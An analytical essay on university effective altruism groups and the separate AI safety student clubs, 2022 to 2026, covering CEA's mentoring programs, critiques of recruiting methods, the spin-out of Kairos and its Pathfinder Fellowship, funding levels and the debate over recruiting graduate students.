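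CEA also asked organizers how many members were "highly engaged", a loose term for people who take significant action because of EA. Organizers at 27 groups counted 55 to 66 members who had become highly engaged that semester. CEA suspected that these counts were too high, and its own "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people were highly engaged because the groups existed. The number who were highly engaged because of UGAP must be smaller, since some of the groups would have existed without it.

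CEA could learn more by following the groups it turns down. In the autumn of 2024 it accepted 66 of the 85 groups that applied to OSP. Comparing those just above and just below the bar would at least show whether mentored groups last longer or graduate more students. Outsiders also can't work out what CEA spends per graduate, because they don't have a figure for its total spending on university groups. When a commenter asked for one in 2024, Pijpers replied that staff was the largest item, followed by Group Support Funding, but had not provided a total six weeks later.

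There is better evidence that university groups matter in general. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks such as AI, or seemed likely to, and asked each to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list to choose from. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%), ahead of 80,000 Hours with 66 and EA conferences with 38. Bergal, who reported the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), warned that the sample was assembled ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of outreach. Respondents also knew who was asking, so they may have thought more readily of projects that Open Philanthropy funds.

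Like Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, this one is weakened by including only people who ended up in or near this work. It is also weak evidence for CEA's mentoring in particular, because only six people named CEA and, Bergal says, the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when UGAP was just getting started. The influence may also often be a matter of timing. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at the same funder, told Bergal that friends in the Oxford group had perhaps led her to take AI safety seriously six months sooner, which then led to a summer research fellowship.

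### What kind of recruiting?

A group can also do harm while graduating many students, if it persuades them without getting them to think. An early critique, *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that student groups were trying so hard to engage many newcomers that they drove away the careful thinkers EA most needed.

Banerjee's essay makes a related complaint from within EA. Within three months of finding EA, Banerjee had flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, heard almost everyone there call AI safety the top priority, and come home agreeing. Months later, after reading critics of EA, Banerjee felt duped. Banerjee blames retreats in particular, where newcomers hear confident claims for days, have no time to look up counterarguments, and are uncomfortable disagreeing among strangers.

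Banerjee then did something similar as a facilitator. At the end of one fellowship, two of the five participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, two named global health and one climate change. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the other three. Banerjee argued that when many facilitators do this, students who care about poverty or animals conclude that EA has no place for them, and each new set of organizers is more uniform than the last. Banerjee acknowledged that facilitators may have less influence than this suggests, because the people who stay may have held similar views from the start.

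Several readers thought the example proved little. One wrote that two out of five is hardly groupthink, and that a better test would be whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words. Banerjee had thought that something had probably gone wrong if students with no background in AI put it first. Another reader objected that nobody expects people who put climate change first to have a degree in climate science. These are fair points about the two students, but they don't excuse neglecting the other three. A former organizer at another university described much the same experience, and felt sure that pretending to prioritize AI safety would have secured CEA money, but had not tried it.

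William MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, replied that groups want to succeed, and that it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement. McCurdy agreed with parts of the criticism. She wrote that CEA presented applicants with counterarguments in interviews, and that it most often declined groups because the organizers agreed with EA ideas without really understanding them. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about how they want to live, but advised people to keep other communities to go back to.

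In 2024 McCurdy told organizers in more detail how groups go wrong. Overzealous organizers put off skeptics and end up with an uncritical group. Some organizers are so open to every cause that they waste their time and misrepresent EA, while others are so dismissive of newcomers' ideas that the group becomes insular. McCurdy added that organizers find these mistakes hard to see in their own groups and should ask outsiders about them.

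CEA's targets for the pilot universities could still encourage the behavior that Banerjee described, because a mentor can count graduates and highly engaged members far more easily than judge how well those students reason. CEA told organizers not to pursue the numbers naively, and said in 2024 that groups were "pretty far" from being overzealous. It has not published anything that would let outsiders check this, such as which causes fellows favor before and after the course, or how many fellows who disagree with their facilitator stay in the group.

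## How AI safety groups separated from effective altruism groups, 2022 to 2026

Students had already been building a separate AI safety movement for over a year when MacAskill suggested in 2023 that the field should have one. An AI safety group is a student club that tries to reduce serious risks from advanced AI through technical or policy work. Many of the early ones began inside EA groups. Organizers ran a reading course on AI, found that it drew students who had ignored the EA group's other activities, and set up a club for them.

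### Five groups and one reading course

The course was AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher who worked at OpenAI, put together the first version in January 2021, and Cambridge's EA group ran it online. *AI safety university groups* (2022), a guide by an organizer at Georgia Tech, describes a format much like the introductory fellowship, with four to six participants, a facilitator, and 90 minutes of discussion a week. But students spent a semester on a subject that gets one session in CEA's syllabus. They learned some machine learning, then read about training AI on human preferences and supervising it on work that people can't easily check.

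Georgia Tech's EA group was about six months old when it ran the course in February 2022. An organizer counted over 35 participants early in the term, while the guide gives 33. About 30 had never been involved with the EA group. About 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards, although the guide has no figure for how many already planned to before the course. The organizers had advertised the course as a look at cutting-edge research and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. They were already considering a separate club, and the university now has an AI Safety Initiative.

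In the spring of 2022, Stanford's EA organizers founded a separate club, Stanford AI Alignment, partly so that the EA group could go back to comparing causes. In *The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi wrote that the EA group's Monday dinners drew many newcomers when the advertised speaker worked on AI. Some of them had heard of the introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt that the EA group had become only about AI. Mukobi estimated that an organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 course participants and five committed members. He advised against starting such a club without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers.

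Oxford's AI safety student group launched in January 2022 as part of a student AI society. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) reports that this approach reached far more technical students than earlier outreach about EA had. Between 24 and 73 people came to each of nine talks, and 65 signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals. The group still had support from EA funders, as Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 for it under a program for growing the EA community. The founders later said that they no longer endorsed everything in their report and were reconsidering its main aim, which was to get more and better technical people into AI safety research. Their successors made the group independent in 2024.

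Alexander Davies started the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022, after encountering arguments about the dangers of AI while doing machine learning research. Harvard's EA group did not found the team, but it supplied members. Davies invited people already known to be interested, mostly because they had read *The Precipice*, taken the Arete fellowship or done AGI Safety Fundamentals, and nearly all of them joined. MIT's EA group had its own AI safety club by February 2022. By autumn the campus had a group called MIT AI Alignment, which worked closely with the Harvard team. Jeyapragasan, who had built up Stanford's EA group, helped organize retreats for both.

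That autumn the Harvard and MIT groups, which had started with about 15 students reading papers together once a week, grew very fast. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), over 230 people applied for their introductory course and about 130 enrolled, but only about 60 were still attending when the organizers reported. Harvard's Arete fellowship had lost almost nobody in its first year. The AI course attracted more people than Arete, but they were less committed, especially at MIT, where more dropped out. By March 2023 the Harvard team had 35 members from the two universities and roughly 50 other students in its course, Nyandoro reported in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* (2023) for the Harvard Crimson.

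### A club or a recruiting pipeline?

A forum post in February 2022 argued that university community building was the wrong model for AI safety, because fewer than 1% of a group's members would ever get jobs in the field. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had attracted about a hundred applicants for every opening, most of them underqualified. The author thought organizers who cared most about AI should leave their groups and recruit instead, by finding promising people and training them for specific jobs.

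The Georgia Tech organizer replied that both employers had attracted many unsuitable applicants because their job advertisements were vague. The organizer thought it made more sense to ask how much harder it was to get a job in AI safety than elsewhere in AI, where jobs were also scarce but student clubs did well. The organizer agreed that an EA club should not focus entirely on AI safety. The post's author answered that students could join Cambridge's online course and attend workshops shared between universities, which would take much less of organizers' time.

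The 1% figure was weak evidence because one person can apply for many jobs and many members never apply for any, so the number of applicants per opening doesn't tell you a member's chance of finding work. The point about organizers' time was better. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* (2022) made the related complaint that groups had copied EA's discussion format when machine learning students would probably prefer projects. Its example was a course at the University of Southern California (USC) that was full of technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds.

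### Reasons to separate, and reasons not to

Organizers who wanted separate clubs mostly argued that people can work on AI safety without being effective altruists. The Harvard and MIT organizers presented AI safety first as an interesting technical problem and second as an extremely important one. Their students' favorite topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many students had dropped out.

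This approach may end up training members to make AI more capable if a club recruits people who enjoy machine learning but fails to persuade them that AI is dangerous. A USC organizer wrote in reply to the Harvard and MIT report that USC students had liked the coding assignments best, but many members still weren't convinced that AGI could threaten humanity's survival. Mukobi wanted to select for altruism and responsibility because of this risk, and the Georgia Tech guide also warned of it. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

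The other common reason was EA's reputation, which got much worse in November 2022 with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 report for the Washington Post, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), described AI safety groups on about 20 campuses. Tiku noted that Mukobi's recruiting email mentioned human extinction but not EA. Leaving out EA seems fairly harmless. Hiding the main concern would be worse, and the Georgia Tech guide had suggested leaving "existential risk" out of advertisements to look more mainstream.

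Tiku also found that the groups kept the same funders after separating. Open Philanthropy offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, said that the movement had drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing. Open Philanthropy replied that those harms deserved a strong response too, and that it had focused on risks others were neglecting. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, worried that people in the field checked each other's work on web forums and bypassed academic experts. Mukobi originally planned for the group to avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who did not share its concerns, which gives Edwards's worry some support.

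The case for keeping EA groups involved depends on their doing things an AI safety club can't. Members of such a club have already chosen their cause, so they are unlikely to ask whether malaria or factory farming should come first. *Why EA community building*, written with comments from CEA's groups team, welcomed AI safety groups but argued that some talented people come to EA groups because they want to know how to do the most good, and would never join a club about AI. It added that the risks from AI might turn out differently from what people expect, in which case it would help to have people who can change course. It also warned that if all the best organizers chose one kind of group, the other would decline.

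### What organizers thought in 2024

By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups worldwide, according to organizers who collected opinions from 13 of them in three stages. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online. Over the next two months, seven groups wrote accounts of what had and hadn't worked. In August, about 15 organizers at a workshop voted on 21 claims and then discussed eight of them. Some of the votes appear below. The half votes presumably come from people who were undecided.

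| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
| It's fine to co-host socials or coworking with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |
| Groups should try to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 |
| Introductory courses should accept fewer than half of applicants | 9 | 2 |

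Organizers had moved away from the Georgia Tech guide's advice on advertising. The vote on truthfulness looks bad, but the claim combined honesty with gloom, so it's hard to know which one people were rejecting. The support for selective admissions is surprising after Yale's experience and seems to have come from organizers' impressions, since they cited no test like Yale's. They also agreed that most large groups were doing too little to reach professors.

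Most of the people who gave these views, about 15 from some of the most successful AI safety groups, opposed sharing socials with the EA club, but they were collectively unsure whether to actively distance themselves from EA. Some said that students curious about AI safety stay away if they think a club belongs to EA, and that the reverse also happens. Others said that contact with EA helped motivation, and that the two clubs often had the same organizers anyway. One compromise was to hold occasional joint events and let each community develop on its own. Because these people came from such successful groups, and there were few of them, their views may not apply to small new clubs.

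### From OSP to Kairos

CEA had also been helping AI safety groups, and by the spring of 2024 it had run a two-semester pilot that matched their organizers with mentors through OSP. In February it hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn this work into a separate organization. When CEA advertised for a second co-founder that spring, it said that AI safety groups needed more specialized support and that some of what worked for EA groups had not worked for them. It also thought an independent organization could attract organizers with no connection to EA.

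Covarrubias and Neav Topaz spun out the new organization, Kairos, that August. Kairos took over the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), the version of OSP for AI safety groups. It also took over SPAR, an online program in which people early in their careers spend three months on a research project with an experienced mentor.

The same month, Zach Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, wrote that CEA would stay "principles-first", meaning it would promote a way of thinking about how to do good rather than any one cause. The principles are caring about how many are helped, the scout mindset taught in the introductory course, impartiality, and accepting tradeoffs. Robinson thought some work on specific causes was just as valuable, but he also thought a community drawn from many causes could notice problems that a group focused only on AI would miss. A year later, CEA's chief of staff wrote that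 the approach had not changed.

CEA still gives AI more attention than any other cause. Of the talks on particular causes at its main 2023 conferences, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Robinson said funding was one reason, because most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that focused mainly on emerging technologies. EA groups now have less need to run a course on AI, but their members still hear a lot about AI from CEA.

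### Pathfinder and the money

The funding of AI safety groups separated from that of effective altruism groups a year after their mentoring did. On July 22, 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and transferred most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it valued the groups as much as ever and that Kairos could give organizers more active support. Kairos combined the grants with FSP to create the Pathfinder Fellowship.

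Under the terms in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group gets $500 to start with, then money for a budget that its organizers draft with a mentor. Groups without a legal entity use a card with a spending limit, so organizers no longer receive group money in their own bank accounts. Only selected graduate students can get a stipend. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for just the funding at any time of year. EA groups have to go to CEA for support instead.

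In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. By 2026 it was supporting over 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 at first. Kairos had also raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving by then to fund all its programs for two years (Kairos, 2026). According to its job advertisement *Head of Groups* (2026), there are nearly 100 AI safety groups, and Kairos has budgeted $9.5 million for them over the two years.

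That comes to roughly $47,500 per group per year, about 20 times the average Group Support Funding grant CEA made to EA groups in 2023–24. The comparison is a bit unfair, because CEA's figure covers only ordinary expenses, whereas Kairos may spend some of its money on regional organizers and new groups. But the gap was already large before Kairos existed. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records a single grant of $550,000 for AI safety outreach to Harvard students, over four times what CEA gave to all 52 of those EA groups together. A student who could run either kind of group now has a strong financial reason to choose AI safety.

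Kairos has counted about 80 people who took full-time jobs at leading AI safety organizations after joining one of its programs. It used an AI agent to search for them, then checked each one by hand, and considers the count conservative. Based partly on surveys before and after its programs, it believes that many of them would not have got these jobs without it. But it has not published a comparison with similar people it turned down, or said how many of the 80 came through student groups rather than SPAR.

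### Finding founders

Until 2026, Kairos mostly waited for organizers to apply. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced a Kairos-funded project to look for organizers. They reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Starting one usually takes a student who has learned about AI safety without a group, knows that support exists, and is willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus.

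Chin and Rodskog look for candidates online and through referrals, then hold a 20-minute call to judge each candidate's commitment, knowledge and available time. They help promising candidates find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder, and may do some of the organizing for them. This could repeat CEA's 2022 mistake of encouraging a few people to start EA groups before they knew enough, and the call may not be enough to prevent it.

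On some campuses, students still go to the EA group to talk about AI safety. The University of Pennsylvania, for example, is on a list of priority schools without an AI safety group, but it has a revived EA club. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the club's members as determined to save humanity from AI.

### Should groups favor graduate students?

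*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) advised groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers, because they could contribute within two or three years. If AI will soon be able to do most research by itself, a first-year student may graduate too late to help. The paper also advised organizers who do useful research not to give it up for group work. One commenter agreed with this second point and regretted much of the time they had spent starting a club in college. Another thought undergraduates would often be the better choice even over a two-year period, because people with little experience had produced some of the best work in the field.

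Georgia Tech's AI safety group chose to recruit more graduate students. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv wrote that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. Their introductory course received over 160 applications in 2024–25, but fewer than a fifth of those who took it became engaged members. They planned to advertise less to undergraduates, though they still wanted first-year students, who have more time to explore and can help run the group for years.

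An organizer at the University of Chicago defended giving beginners their first research experience, arguing that it might get them into an AI safety job a year sooner, although the whole path would still take three years or more. The organizer thought that student groups could achieve much more if advanced AI was at least five years away, and so should plan for that case. Students who expected it sooner tended to drop out of college, as three at Chicago had done. The organizers polled in 2024 had also found graduate students hard to attract.

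Kairos has since decided in favor of supporting people early in their careers, including undergraduates. It used to estimate that its most promising participants, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder, needed one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, though this doesn't describe a typical member. Kairos thinks the main cause is that people feel more urgency, and cites students dropping out of university to work on AI safety. The shorter time makes students look like a better investment for a funder that wants results soon. It also means that some students are making very large decisions soon after joining a group, which was Banerjee's concern about EA groups in 2023.
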